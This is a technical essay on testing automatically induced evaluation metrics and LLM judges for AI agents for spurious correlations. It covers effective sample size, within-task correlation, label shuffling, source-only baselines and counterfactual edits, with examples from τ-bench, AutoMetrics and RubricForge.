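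Whether the airline metric's actual tau of 0.2469 could be luck depends on ρ. If the trajectories are equivalent to 53 independent examples, the correlation is probably more than luck, but if they are equivalent to 30, it could easily be luck. Neither calculation accounts for AutoMetrics having chosen the metrics from 30 candidates.

Adding rollouts from the same requests makes a metric that doesn't measure quality more likely to pass a significance test. Suppose a metric's score depends only on the request and has no real connection with quality. It should pass a 5% test 5% of the time. With 25 requests, eight rollouts each and a ρ of 0.8, the real standard error is √6.6 times the one the test uses, so the metric passes about 45% of the time. With 80 rollouts each, which adds 1,800 trajectories, it passes about 81% of the time. At a ρ of 0.4, the figures are 31% and 73%.

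Mustahsan and colleagues make this mistake when they recommend a confidence interval for an agent's accuracy that divides by the total number of runs, which treats repeated runs on a question as independent. Their variance formula, a page later, shows why that interval is too narrow for an agent that will face new questions.

A validation set offers little protection if it contains other rollouts of the same requests. The metric would identify those requests too, and the agreement would look like confirmation. Quinn and colleagues therefore kept each task within one part of their data.

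### More chances to fit the source

The claims about information and certainty follow from arithmetic. Extra data from the same sources may also make the learned metric worse, but this depends on the learner, and there is less evidence for it.

We can calculate how much a metric can gain from recognising requests. A metric that uses only the request does best by giving each trajectory that request's average success rate. Its Pearson correlation with the labels is √ρ, because ρ is the share of the labels' variance that lies between requests. At a ρ of 0.4 the correlation is 0.63, and at 0.8 it is 0.89. Such a metric would look excellent on this data, but it couldn't tell a good run from a bad run on the same request, and it would have no basis for scoring runs on a new request.

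More rollouts make this shortcut easier to learn. With 80 runs of each request instead of one, a learner has a precise success rate rather than a single unreliable label, and it has 80 slightly different wordings of the conversation in which to find a feature that identifies the request. A large neural network could memorise all this. AutoMetrics is less able to, because its regression only weighs whole metrics and the model that writes the criteria is given only a sample of the trajectories. But eight copies of each request make it more likely that several of the good examples in that sample come from the same request, and whatever they share can then be mistaken for a sign of quality.

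Choosing the best of 30 candidates can also produce a spurious correlation. If all 30 depended only on the request and had nothing to do with quality, the best would typically reach a tau of about 0.31 with 30 effective examples and 0.23 with 53. These values are for independent candidates. Real candidates overlap, which lowers both values. The airline metric's tau of 0.2469 lies between them, so if it was measured on the trajectories used for the selection, chance alone could produce a value that high.

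In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) found direct evidence of models fitting a source. They examined three language-understanding datasets in which a small number of crowd workers had written most of the examples. Models did better when the input included an identifier for the worker, although who wrote a question should have no bearing on its answer. The models could also recognise the most productive workers from their text, and they often did badly on examples by workers who had written none of the training data.

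A prolific annotator is much like a request with many rollouts, since each supplies enough examples for a model to learn patterns specific to that source. The study predates current language models and concerns trained classifiers rather than written criteria. It also doesn't settle whether adding examples from the same workers made the models worse on new workers or merely failed to help. For induced metrics, the claim that more data from the same sources makes them worse remains the least certain of the three.

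Repeated rollouts have the advantage of holding the request constant. If an agent succeeds on a request five times and fails three times, the request can't explain the difference, so something in the agent's conduct probably does. A learner that compared only runs on the same request could use this. AutoMetrics pools all the trajectories, so differences between requests and differences in conduct both count towards the correlation. If ρ is 0.8, differences between requests account for 80% of the variance in the labels.

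### When synthesis from limited data helps

Synthetic data made from a few examples can still be useful. Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, started with 1,000 pairs of answers for which humans had judged which was better, and used synthetic pairs to train a much better reward model.

LENS generates new embeddings instead of new text. A language model first turns each answer into an embedding. A small network called a variational autoencoder then learns to compress each embedding into 16 numbers and reconstruct it. LENS adds a little random noise to the compressed versions and expands them into new embeddings. It pairs those made from preferred answers with those made from rejected ones.

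To test a reward model, Tao and colleagues had a language model write 16 answers to each prompt, let the reward model pick one, and had a stronger reward model score the choice. The table shows the average scores on HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpful and harmless answers, as the training set grew to two, four and eight times its original size.

| How the synthetic pairs were made | Original | 2× | 4× | 8× |
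|---|---|---|---|---|
| LENS | 1.43 | 1.86 | 1.94 | 2.20 |
| New answers, ranked by another reward model | 1.49 | 1.57 | 1.78 | 1.93 |
| New answers, ranked by the model's own probabilities | 1.49 | 1.37 | 1.25 | 1.32 |
| Noise added directly to the embeddings | 1.43 | 1.46 | 1.32 | 1.46 |
| Embeddings drawn from a normal distribution | 1.43 | 1.23 | 1.12 | 0.94 |

Starting from the same 1,000 pairs, adding synthetic data can make the reward model better or worse. With the crudest method, each increase in synthetic data made the model worse, and on a second dataset, of summaries, its score fell from 0.78 to 0.43. This is the clearest measured case of harm from more synthetic data, but the likely cause is that the synthetic pairs no longer reflected human preferences, which is a different problem from repeating a few tasks.

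Ranking new answers with another reward model improves results because it brings in what that model learned from its own, much larger training data. LENS has no outside judge, so its improvement comes from assuming that if people preferred one answer to another, they would also prefer a slight variation of the first to a slight variation of the second. Where this is true, it constrains the reward model on answers that people haven't judged.

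Tao and colleagues set out the conditions in two theorems. Under the first, the reward gap between a synthetic preferred answer and a synthetic rejected one is at least the original gap minus two penalties. One penalty grows with the amount of noise and the square root of the number of compressed dimensions, and the other with the error in reconstructing the embeddings. The original preference therefore has to be clear, the noise small and the reconstruction accurate. The results of an experiment with different amounts of noise were consistent with this. The score was 1.96 with a noise variance of 0.01, but 1.63 at 0.001, which produced little variety, and 1.51 at 1, which produced unrealistic embeddings.

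The second theorem requires a minimum number of original pairs and a reconstruction error that shrinks as that number grows. In practice the minimum seems low, since expanding a set of only 100 original pairs fourfold raised the score from 0.68 to 0.93.

The airline experiment uses less varied sources than LENS does. LENS starts from a sample of many different conversations and summaries, and Tao and colleagues test it on prompts from the same datasets, so it fills gaps between real examples that are already spread out. The airline experiment's twenty-five requests leave out most of what customers might ask, and more runs on those requests don't add it. LENS wouldn't cover new kinds of request either. The final scores in the LENS tests also came from another reward model, so any bias the two reward models share would count as an improvement.

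### The optimisation result

The airline metric, learned from 25 requests, was a useful guide for improving an agent on other requests. This seems to count against the whole worry, because a metric that reflected mainly the peculiarities of those 25 requests should have been a poor guide.

Ryan and colleagues gave the metric to GEPA, a program that improves an agent by having a language model reflect on feedback from earlier runs and rewrite the agent's prompt. GEPA used the 25 training requests, and the researchers tested the agent on the other 25. The unoptimised agent, based on Qwen3-32B, succeeded in 60% of cases over five trials. After 2,000 rollouts with the true database check as the target, accuracy was 0.680 ± 0.11, compared with 0.720 ± 0.06 with the induced metrics. The improvement over the baseline is statistically significant (p < 0.05), but the results do not establish a difference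 between the two optimised agents.

This is good evidence against the most pessimistic reading, that the metric could only recognise the training requests. Such a metric would give the optimiser nothing useful for the test requests. At least some of the feedback must have concerned things that both sets share, and the most obvious candidate is airline policy, which the rubrics partly restate.

The size of the effect is harder to judge because the test set has only 25 tasks. A gain of 12 percentage points is three more successes per trial, and the four-point difference between the two optimised agents is one. The published margins of error come from repeated trials on the same tasks, so they do not include the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. If ρ is between 0.4 and 0.8, the effective sample size formula gives a margin of about 13 to 16 points for an accuracy of 0.72 on new requests of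 the same kind. Comparing two agents on the same tasks is more precise because both get the same easy and hard requests, but the result then applies only to those requests.

The two halves of the benchmark also share the same policy, simulated customers and database check, and differ only in the individual requests. An idle agent would probably pass nine or ten of the 25 test requests. An optimiser could therefore gain three successes on those requests alone by making the agent more cautious, even if the agent served no one better. Caution can't explain the whole score, though. A score of 72% means 18 successes, and around eight of them must have required more than leaving the database alone.

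The comparison with the true check also doesn't show that the metric is as accurate as the check. GEPA learns from written feedback, and a judge that explains which baggage rule the agent broke gives it more information than a success-or-failure result. A metric with a tau of only 0.2469 could therefore give useful feedback but still rank agents poorly.

A test on 25 requests from the same benchmark can detect a metric that has overfit to individual requests, and the airline metric did reasonably well on that test. The test cannot detect an artifact that runs through all 50 requests, such as credit for inaction, because the metric, the optimised agent and the final score would all share it. Adding more requests or rollouts from this benchmark would not help detect such an artifact, because they would all come from the same source.

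## Tests that regroup or shuffle the data

A team can test a metric for spurious correlations without producing new outputs if it knows which task, model and prompt template each example came from. It can regroup the scores and labels, shuffle the labels, or try to predict the labels from information that shouldn't be enough to predict them. These tests catch different artifacts, so a metric that passes one may fail another.

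### Holding out whole sources

The most direct test is to induce the metric twice. The first time, the team assigns trajectories to the training and test sets at random, so runs of the same task end up in both. The second time, it assigns whole tasks, so no task appears in both sets. Every step that uses labels, including writing the criteria, must use only the training set. If the metric agrees with the labels much better under the random split, part of that agreement came from recognising tasks. The team can run the same comparison for generating models or templates, holding out one at a time.

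Classifiers can score much lower on unseen tasks than on a random split. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) tested classifiers that look for attacks in logs of agents' tool calls. It measured them by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. A classifier that used only metadata about the calls reached 0.898 on a random split but 0.640 on unseen tasks. Adding the content of the calls raised these scores to 0.992 and 0.891. Different tasks use different tools, so the classifier could learn which tools went with each task and its usual label.

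In other cases, part of the result survives. Zhao (2026), in *GRADE*, tried to predict agents' failures from graphs of which steps in a run depend on which earlier ones. Adding features from these graphs to a simple baseline raised the AUC on runs of the coding agent SWE-agent by 0.085 when runs of the same task could appear in both the training and test sets. When Zhao kept all runs of a task in the same set, adding the features lowered the AUC by 0.011. On τ-bench, the same change reduced the gain from 0.046 to 0.028. Trained predictors like these can memorise more than a handful of written criteria can, so the gap between the two splits may well be smaller for an induced rubric.

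A large dataset doesn't make up for a random split. *AgentDrift* (2026) has more than 12,000 trajectories, but every task template appears in the training, validation and test sets, so, as the paper acknowledges, its split measures generalisation to new trajectories rather than new tasks. AutoLibra's random hold-out had the same limitation. Ryan and colleagues held out 25 airline tasks, but used them to test the optimised agent rather than the metric's agreement with the labels.

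A drop on unseen tasks doesn't identify the artifact, and there may not be one. The training tasks may never have involved something that matters in the test tasks, such as travelling with a pet, so the metric has no criterion for it. With only 25 tasks, a few unusually hard ones in the test set can also cause a drop, so the team should repeat the split several times. A split by task tests only for dependence on tasks, because the same model and template may have produced the examples on both sides.

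### Agreement between tasks and within them

A cheaper test splits the correlation itself into two parts and doesn't require a second run of the pipeline. Suppose an agent handles two requests, a seat change and a complicated refund, three times each. People rate each run out of 10, and a metric scores it from 1 to 5. (The numbers are invented.)

| Request | Human rating | Metric's score |
|---|---|---|
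| Seat change, run 1 | 9 | 4 |
| Seat change, run 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Seat change, run 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Refund, run 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Refund, run 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Refund, run 3 | 2 | 1 |

Across all six runs, the Pearson correlation between ratings and scores is 0.91. But the metric gives the best and worst seat-change runs the same score, and it does the same for the refund runs. The correlation comes entirely from the seat-change runs having higher ratings and scores than the refund runs.

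To make this exact, write x for the scores and y for the ratings, with overall averages x̄ and ȳ. Task t has mₜ runs, with averages x̄ₜ and ȳₜ. The sum in the numerator of the correlation then splits into a between-task part and a within-task part:

Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) = Σₜ mₜ(x̄ₜ − x̄)(ȳₜ − ȳ) + Σₜ Σ(x − x̄ₜ)(y − ȳₜ)

In the example, the between-task part makes up the entire total of 22.5, and the within-task part is 0. Subtracting each task's averages from its scores and ratings and correlating what remains gives a within-task correlation. The within-task version of Kendall's tau compares only runs of the same task. Each task in the example has one pair in the right order, one in the wrong order and one tie, so the within-task tau is 0, although the tau over all six runs is 0.64.

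Real judges show a milder version of this. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, examined a judge's scores for four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 overall but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Picking the highest-scoring answer gave 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have given. The judge's coarse scores also contributed to this shortfall, because 67% of the comparisons between answers were ties.

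Comparing two agents on the same tasks, or picking the best of several runs, depends on the within-task part. A team looking for the worst conversations in a day's traffic can also use the between-task part, which isn't always spurious. Agents do perform worse on hard requests, and a good metric should reflect that. The warning sign is therefore a within-task correlation near zero, and a high between-task correlation alone is no cause for concern. Even a strong within-task correlation could be spurious, because the metric could be relying on a feature such as length, which also varies between runs of the same task.

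There are two ways to combine the tasks. One definition in *Ties Matter* (2023), a paper on evaluating translation metrics, computes a correlation for each item and averages them. With few outputs per item, these correlations are noisy, and an item's correlation is undefined if all its scores or all its labels are equal. Dilanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, instead take the score differences between every two translations of the same text and compute one correlation from all the differences. If every task has the same number of runs, this gives the same result as subtracting each task's average from its scores.

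### Why low temperatures leave little to compare

A task provides evidence about within-task agreement only if some of its runs turned out better than others. At temperatures near zero, many tasks provide no such evidence because the agent succeeds every time or fails every time.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers a model that answers true-or-false questions. At a temperature of 1, its chance of being right varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, so the variance between questions is 1/12 and the average variance within a question is 1/6. At a temperature of 0, the model always gives its more probable answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. The variance between questions rises to 1/4, and the variance within questions falls to 0. The total is 1/4 in both cases, so the share that lies between questions rises from one third to 1.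 This share is the within-task correlation ρ in the formula for effective sample size. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, partly because doing so can turn the noise into differences between questions, which further runs can't average out.

The low temperatures in the airline experiment may have had a milder form of this effect. A request that produced eight successes or eight failures can't show whether the metric distinguishes good runs from bad ones.

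*Divergent Paths* (2026) tests whether a representation of an agent's trajectory can separate successful from failed runs of the same task. It uses only tasks on which the agent produced at least five of each. Requiring this of three agent models at once left 12 tasks in one comparison and 4 in another. With 12 tasks, a single one could move the average by several points. None of the 25 airline requests could have met the requirement, because each had only eight runs and meeting it takes at least ten.

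### Shuffling the labels

If a pipeline finds a convincing metric even when the labels are meaningless, its result on the real labels isn't worth much. To test this, the team takes each task's complete set of labels and assigns it to another task at random. It then reruns the whole pipeline, including the generation of criteria, and measures tau in the same way as before. After many repetitions, it can calculate

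p = (1 + number of shuffled taus at least as high as the real one) / (1 + number of shuffles)

With 19 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.05. Each shuffle requires inducing the metric again, including its criteria. Rerunning only the regression with the original criteria would be faster, but it would repeat the gene researchers' mistake, because those criteria have already been fitted to the real labels.

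A shuffle must keep each task's labels together. Shuffling 200 airline labels one by one would break up the long series of successes or failures on the same task and make chance correlations look rarer than they are. If tasks have different numbers of runs, the team should swap labels only between tasks with the same number of runs.

Shuffling by task detects chance correlations, including those that arise because the pipeline tried many candidates. It doesn't detect an artifact that is systematically correlated with success in these data. For example, if requests about membership usually succeed, shuffling breaks that link, so a metric that only identifies such requests will do far better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, as a good metric would.

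A second shuffle addresses this case by exchanging labels only between runs of the same request. Each request keeps its success rate, but the labels no longer show which of its runs succeeded. If the pipeline still reaches nearly the same tau, most of the agreement came from recognising requests. The test has little power at low temperatures, because all eight runs of a request often have the same label and exchanging them changes nothing.

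Comparing two versions of an agent allows a test that needs less computation. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) had 24 episodes for each τ²-bench task, so it randomly reversed the sign of the difference between two configurations for all of a task's episodes together. If neither configuration is better, the observed average difference should resemble the averages that these reversals produce.

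### Predicting the label without reading the output

Another approach is to measure how well a predictor does without access to the work it scores. Perrella, Proietti and colleagues built such predictors for machine translation and called them sentinel metrics. One is a network trained on past human ratings that receives only the source sentence, not its translation.

In *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Proietti and colleagues, 2024), this sentinel ranked fourth among the metrics for Chinese to English when all the translations were pooled, while GEMBA-MQM, a judge based on GPT-4, ranked seventh. When only translations of the same sentence were compared, the sentinel fell to last place and GEMBA-MQM rose to joint first. A year later, Dilanni and Deutsch found the same pattern for English to German. A source-only sentinel had a pooled correlation of 0.262,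 higher than the 0.149 of BLEU, a standard word-overlap metric, but its correlation among translations of the same sentence was exactly 0.

The sentinel had presumably learned which sentences are hard to translate, and good metrics may have learned this too. XCOMET-Ensemble, one of the best, had a correlation of 0.750 with the sentinel and 0.650 with human ratings. It almost never gave a score above 0.9 to translations of more than 400 characters, although people rated many of them perfect or nearly perfect. Perrella and colleagues point out that XCOMET-Ensemble and the sentinel share much of their training data and design, which would raise their correlation anyway.

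For an agent metric, the equivalent is a model that predicts success from the customer's request alone. The team should train this model on some tasks and test it on others. If it predicts the labels about as well as the metric does, or if the metric correlates more strongly with the model's predictions than with the labels, the metric may mostly be measuring task difficulty.

Evaluations also need a baseline built from length and step count, just as Durmus and colleagues used density as a baseline. Zhao fitted a simple model to counts of steps, tool calls, decisions and agents. In six collections of trajectories, the model predicted failure with an AUC of 0.619 on τ-bench and up to 0.765 on web tasks. But when Zhao trained it on five collections and tested it on the sixth, it did worse than chance on τ-bench and on SWE-Gym, a collection of coding tasks, where the relation between run size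 and failure was reversed. Run size therefore behaves like a spurious correlate, predicting failure within each collection but sometimes misleading in a new one.

A metric should also improve on such a baseline when the two are combined, since even if the metric outperforms the baseline on its own, much of its agreement may still come from length. The baseline must be flexible, because one that is too simple can exaggerate the metric's contribution. On SWE-Gym, Zhao's dependency features appeared to add 0.142 to the AUC of the four counts. After Zhao added a logarithm and a reciprocal of run size to the baseline, the features lowered the AUC by 0.006. Most of their apparent contribution had come from a curved relation between size and failure that the simpler baseline couldn't fit.

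If the data include several agents, the baseline should also include the agent's identity. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) found that a predictor of success reached an AUC of 0.715 even when it assigned the same difficulty to every task, because it had estimates of the agents' abilities and strong agents succeed more often. Giving each task the average difficulty of its benchmark raised the AUC to 0.806, again without information about the individual task.

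These baselines cover only the features someone thought to include. A good result for a baseline also doesn't prove that the metric uses the same feature. Some features are legitimate evidence. For example, an agent that calls the same tool forty times is probably stuck.

### Identifying the source from the scores

If two outputs are equally good, a metric's scores shouldn't help identify which model wrote each one. To test this, a team selects outputs with the same label and trains a simple classifier to identify the generating model, template or annotator from the scores on each criterion. The sources should cover the same tasks, or the classifier may only be recognising the tasks. If it does better than chance on held-out tasks, the scores contain information about the source that the labels don't.

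*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) uses a closely related test to check whether an LLM judge's verdict depends on which agent did the work, once the task and the true outcome are fixed. All four judges failed the test for two customer-service agents on 155 τ-bench tasks, and all three judges in the main analysis of coding agents also failed it.

This kind of dependence can reverse a comparison. Let J be the rate at which a judge passes the old agent's successes minus the rate at which it passes that agent's failures. Then

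judged difference = J × true difference + δ

where δ is the effect of any change in the judge's error rates between the old agent and the new one. If J is 0.6 and the new agent is really 9 points better, a judge whose error rates stay the same will report an improvement of 5.4 points. If the judge is stricter with the new agent, and this lowers its pass rate by more than 5.4 points, the worse agent comes out ahead. (The 0.6 is only an illustration.) One of the τ-bench judges did reverse a nine-point gap, because it penalised a procedural habit that the benchmark's own reward ignores.

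A good overall correlation doesn't rule this out. On the coding tasks, the judges' scores had rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.79 with the real test results. Yet in eight of the 60 comparisons between versions, a judge's scores showed a clear improvement that the test results couldn't confirm.

This test's weak point is that outputs with the same label may not be equally good. A success-or-failure label doesn't distinguish a near miss from a complete failure, so a metric can prefer one agent's failures because they are better. Li found that judges accepted more failed patches from more capable coding agents, and those patches may have been closer to correct. The procedural habit may also have been a fault that the database check can't detect. The test can show that scores depend on the source, but a person has to read some of the outputs to find out why.

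### Standard errors that respect tasks

The effective sample size shows in advance how much repeated runs overlap. Once the results are in, a clustered standard error measures the effect directly. Let n be the number of results, s the individual results and s̄ their average. Miller's formula starts from the ordinary standard error, SE, and adds a term for every two results i and j in the same cluster c:

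SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σᵢ Σ_{j≠i} (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

If results in a cluster tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products of their deviations are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If the results are unrelated, the products roughly cancel. Suppose an agent attempts 25 airline requests eight times each, succeeding every time on 15 and failing every time on the other 10. The ordinary standard error of its 60% success rate is 3.5 percentage points, but the clustered standard error is 9.8, the same as if each request had been run once.

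Miller compared the two errors on real results. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered error was 3.05 times as large as the other. It was 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which has the same math problems in several languages, but only 1.10 times as large on RACE-H, another reading test. The software library *evalci* (2026) calculates clustered errors for repeated runs of the same item.

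The formula applies to an average. For a correlation such as tau, a team can bootstrap by drawing whole tasks at random, with replacement, and recalculating tau from all the runs of those tasks. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* repeated a similar procedure 10,000 times. Resampling tasks can change a conclusion. Zhao's gain of 0.046 on τ-bench was clearly above zero when only the random assignment of runs to folds varied, but when Zhao resampled the tasks, the 95% interval included zero (−0.005 to 0.100).

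If a metric's agreement is significant by the ordinary test but not by the clustered one, the result may depend on a few tasks. The correction widens the interval around an estimate but doesn't change the estimate, so an artifact present in a thousand tasks will still produce a narrow interval around a misleading number. The correction also needs a reasonable number of tasks. Zhao gives no task-level interval for SWE-agent because too few of its tasks had a successful run.

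### RubricForge on unseen tasks

RubricForge, Quinn and colleagues' system for evolving the text of a rubric, shows what a split by task can reveal. Its search starts from a generic rubric. A judge applies the current rubric to a few training trajectories. A language model then rewrites the rubric, using the cases the judge got wrong and their true outcomes. The final rubric is the one that agrees best with the validation labels. The τ-bench data had 85 trajectories for training (12 of them successes), 26 for validation and 62 for testing.

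In validation, the generic rubric matched the true outcome on 17 of 26 trajectories, and the chosen rubric matched it on 20. However, the researchers had chosen that rubric as the best of six on the same 26 trajectories. Also, 22 of the trajectories were failures, so a judge that always answered "fail" would have been right more often than either rubric.

The test set gives a fuller picture:

| Judge | Successes passed (of 10) | Failures passed (of 52) | Accuracy | AUC |
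|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricForge | 2 | 6 | 0.774 | 0.485 |
| Generic rubric | 2 | 9 | 0.726 | 0.500 |
| Always "fail" | 0 | 0 | 0.839 | 0.500 |

RubricForge's accuracy hardly changed from its validation value of 0.769, so there is no sign that the rubric collapsed on new tasks. But its lead over the generic rubric shrank from 11.5 percentage points to 4.8. The remaining lead is only three trajectories and could easily be chance (p = 0.248). The test also showed a problem that was not apparent from validation accuracy. The new rubric recognised no more successes than the old one, and its AUC of 0.485 means that its scores ranked successes above failures no better than chance. The validation set had only four successes, too few to measure this reliably, although a comparison with the "always fail" judge would have given an early warning.

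Quinn and colleagues acknowledge that RubricForge isn't significantly more accurate, but argue that accuracy is the wrong measure because false passes matter most. Passing a failed trajectory can lead a team to release a broken agent, while failing a good one only leads to a retry. RubricForge reduced false passes from 9 to 6 of the 52 failures, a cut of one third, though the paper describes it as about half. The two judges agreed on every other trajectory, so RubricForge didn't wrongly fail any more successful ones.

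The two errors have different consequences, but a judge can easily keep false passes low by passing almost nothing, and the judge that always answers "fail" has none. A team that relies on the judge also needs its passes to be right. Of the eight trajectories RubricForge passed, two (25%) had succeeded, so a team that released whatever it passed would mostly release failures. The generic rubric's passes were correct 18% of the time, and 16% of all the test trajectories were successes.

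The published counts also allow a rough version of the source test. Among failed trajectories, the generic rubric passed 7 of 16 from the airline and 2 of 36 from the shop, while RubricForge passed 4 from the airline and 2 from the shop. The verdicts therefore seem to depend on the domain even when the outcome is the same, though airline failures may be harder to spot. The three additional failures that RubricForge caught were all airline trajectories, each from a different task.

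Length is another possible correlate. Neither judge passed any of the 17 failures in the longest third of trajectories, but in the shortest third the generic rubric passed 5 of 18 failures and RubricForge passed 3. Quinn and colleagues conclude that RubricForge's advantage isn't an artifact of length, but the same numbers would appear if both judges treated a long conversation as a sign of failure. A baseline fitted to length would help settle the question, but the surface-feature rule in their comparison can't serve as one because it passed all 62 trajectories.

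### Artifacts that every source shares

All these tests measure differences between groups, so they can't detect an artifact that is the same in every group. In the RubricForge experiment, one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, acted as the agent in every trajectory and as the judge. If that model has a habit as an agent that it also scores favorably as a judge, the habit is present in the training, validation and test sets, and no way of dividing the 173 trajectories would reveal it.

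τ-bench's database check is a similar case because it gives credit for inaction. On an impossible request, the runs that pass are those in which the agent left the database unchanged, so a metric that rewards caution could agree with the labels even within tasks. The metric would also pass the shuffling test, since shuffled labels would give a much lower tau than the real ones.

To find such an artifact, a team needs examples in which it no longer correlates with success. Zhao discovered that run size was unreliable only by comparing collections with different tasks, agents and ways of measuring success. Within τ-bench alone, run size would have looked like a modest but genuine predictor of failure.

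## Tests that alter the outputs or examine the criteria

If no existing examples separate a suspected artifact from quality, a team can make some by editing the outputs it already has. It can also use another model to look for flaws in the criteria, or ask an expert in the field to read them.

### Making an output worse on purpose

Ryan and colleagues tested AutoMetrics with two kinds of edit. For harmful edits, a language model looks at examples from a dataset, proposes up to three general ways to make an output worse, and then applies each one. Harmless edits include rephrasing, reordering and replacing words with synonyms. Sensitivity is the share of harmfully edited outputs that score lower than their originals:

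Sensitivity = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[worseᵢ < originalᵢ]

The bracket counts as 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't, so a tie is a miss. Stability is one minus the average change in score after a harmless edit:

Stability = 1 − (1/N) Σᵢ |originalᵢ − sameᵢ|

N is the number of outputs, and the scores are normalised first. A metric has to do well on both measures, because a metric that gives every output the same score has a perfect stability of 1 but a sensitivity of 0.

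AutoMetrics detected 81.0% to 97.8% of the degradations across three datasets (sentence simplification, chatbot answers and travel plans), while random scores would detect 50%. Its scores were also more stable than random ones on all three. But LLM judges that had not learned from labels also did well on these tests, so the results mostly confirm that language models can detect when a text gets worse.

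The test depends on the edits having their intended effect. To check this, a colleague from outside the project rated 150 sentence simplifications: 30 originals, 30 with harmless edits and 90 with harmful ones. The ratings had a sensitivity of 0.8275 and a stability of 0.8000, which Ryan and colleagues take as a sign that the edits worked.

The agreement is only rough. About one in six of the harmful edits didn't lower the person's rating. If the normalised ratings ran from 0 to 1, the harmless edits moved them by a fifth of the scale on average, though some of this may be due to the rater's inconsistency. The check also covered only sentence simplification, where a person can compare two versions quickly. It is harder to judge whether a long travel plan has become worse.

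The stability figures may also be too high. The instructions for harmless edits tell the model to return the output unchanged if any edit would make it worse, and every unchanged output pushes stability towards 1.

### What the edits leave in place

Sensitivity compares each output only with an edited copy of itself. Suppose a metric's score is the sum of a part q that responds to quality and a part a that depends on the topic. Making a plan for a winter trip to Japan worse lowers q, but the plan is still about Japan, so

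worse − original = (q′ + a) − (q + a) = q′ − q

where q′ is the value of q after the edit. The topic cancels out, however large a is. A metric could give every Japanese plan two extra points and still have a sensitivity of 100%.

The travel rubric that mentions KFC at Christmas could pass the test for the same reason. If an edit replaces named sights with vague references, the plan loses points whether the trip is to Sapporo or Kauai. But the KFC detail can still affect a comparison of plans for different destinations, because a then differs between the plans. Travel plans were one of the three datasets in the test, so AutoMetrics detected at least 81% of the degradations there, but that isn't evidence that its criteria are free of details about Japan.

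Like other machine-made bad examples, the harmful edits can contain artifacts. If the one to three strategies for a dataset mostly remove detail, a metric that only counts words would catch nearly every case. A team can check for this by calculating the sensitivity of word count on the same edits. If word count and the metric being tested have similar sensitivity, the team has learned little about the metric from the test.

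### Changing the artifact and nothing else

A stricter test checks whether a metric relies on a specific suspected artifact. The team edits an output to change the artifact but not the quality, and a sound metric should give both versions about the same score. The team then changes the quality but not the artifact, and the score should change. Researchers call each original and its edited version a counterfactual pair.

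A plan for Christmas in Sapporo might include dinner at KFC, a named ramen shop, the winter illuminations and three links. The edited version replaces only the KFC dinner, with strawberry cream cake, another Christmas custom in Japan. If the score drops, the metric is rewarding one custom over another that is just as good.

The reverse test keeps KFC and the three links but replaces the ramen shop with a hotel buffet and the illuminations with a shopping mall. This plan has much less local character and should score clearly lower. If it doesn't, KFC and the links are probably keeping the score high. The links should also have their own pair, for example one that adds three links to a plan for a traveller who wants to print it.

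For the airline agent, the suspected artifact is restraint, because τ-bench sometimes gives credit for doing nothing. A customer whose plans have changed asks to cancel a ticket. Under τ-bench's policy, the agent should cancel a business-class booking but refuse to cancel an uninsured basic-economy ticket bought last week. Changing that one detail of the booking reverses the correct action, so a team can write four versions of nearly the same conversation. The scores here are invented:

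| Booking | Agent cancels | Agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Business class | 3 (correct) | 4 (wrong) |
| Basic economy, uninsured, bought last week | 1 (wrong) | 5 (correct) |

The two correct conversations are equal in quality but differ in restraint, while the two refusals are equal in restraint but differ in quality. Across the table, refusals average 4.5 and cancellations 2.0, a gap of 2.5 points for restraint. Correct actions average 4.0 and wrong ones 2.5, a gap of only 1.5 points for correctness. A sound metric would show a large gap for correctness and almost none for restraint.

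To label one of these pairs, someone only has to confirm that the two versions are equally good, or that one is better, which is easier than rating either on a scale. One pair proves little, though, because a judge's scores vary between runs and an edit can change more than intended. A team should therefore write pairs for many different requests and average the score differences. Even then, the test covers only artifacts that someone has thought of.

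### Outputs with a known amount of damage

*LLM as a Meta-Judge* (Eigler, Libovický and Hurych, 2026) replaces human ratings entirely with levels of deliberate damage to a text. A language model rewrites a correct reference text at six levels, from 0 (a paraphrase) to 5 (a severe distortion of the facts). A good metric should give lower scores at higher levels, so the paper rates each metric by the negative of the rank correlation between its scores and the damage levels.

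To test this, they ranked the same metrics by their agreement with human ratings and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which they call the meta-correlation. A value of 1 means the artificial damage and the human ratings put the metrics in the same order. They tried three language models, each with and without examples of damage in the prompt.

| Task | Lowest of six set-ups | Highest of six set-ups |
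|---|---|---|
| Answering questions in Czech | 0.777 | 0.956 |
| Answering questions in English (MOCHA) | 0.211 | 0.872 |
| Summarising news | 0.043 | 0.833 |
| Translating Czech to Ukrainian | 0.794 | 0.945 |
| Translating English to Czech | 0.276 | 0.491 |
| Translating English to Hausa | 0.032 | 0.543 |

The method works well for questions in Czech, where five different wordings of the damage instructions made little difference. For summaries, its performance depends heavily on which model does the damage. A team with a new task wouldn't know which case its task resembled without some human ratings, and Eigler and colleagues concede that a small set of ratings may still be necessary.

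The high values for Ukrainian are partly an artifact. ROUGE, a word-overlap metric, discards Cyrillic letters by default, so its variants failed on Ukrainian text. Both rankings put these variants near the bottom, which raises the correlation between the rankings but is not evidence that the damage resembles real errors.

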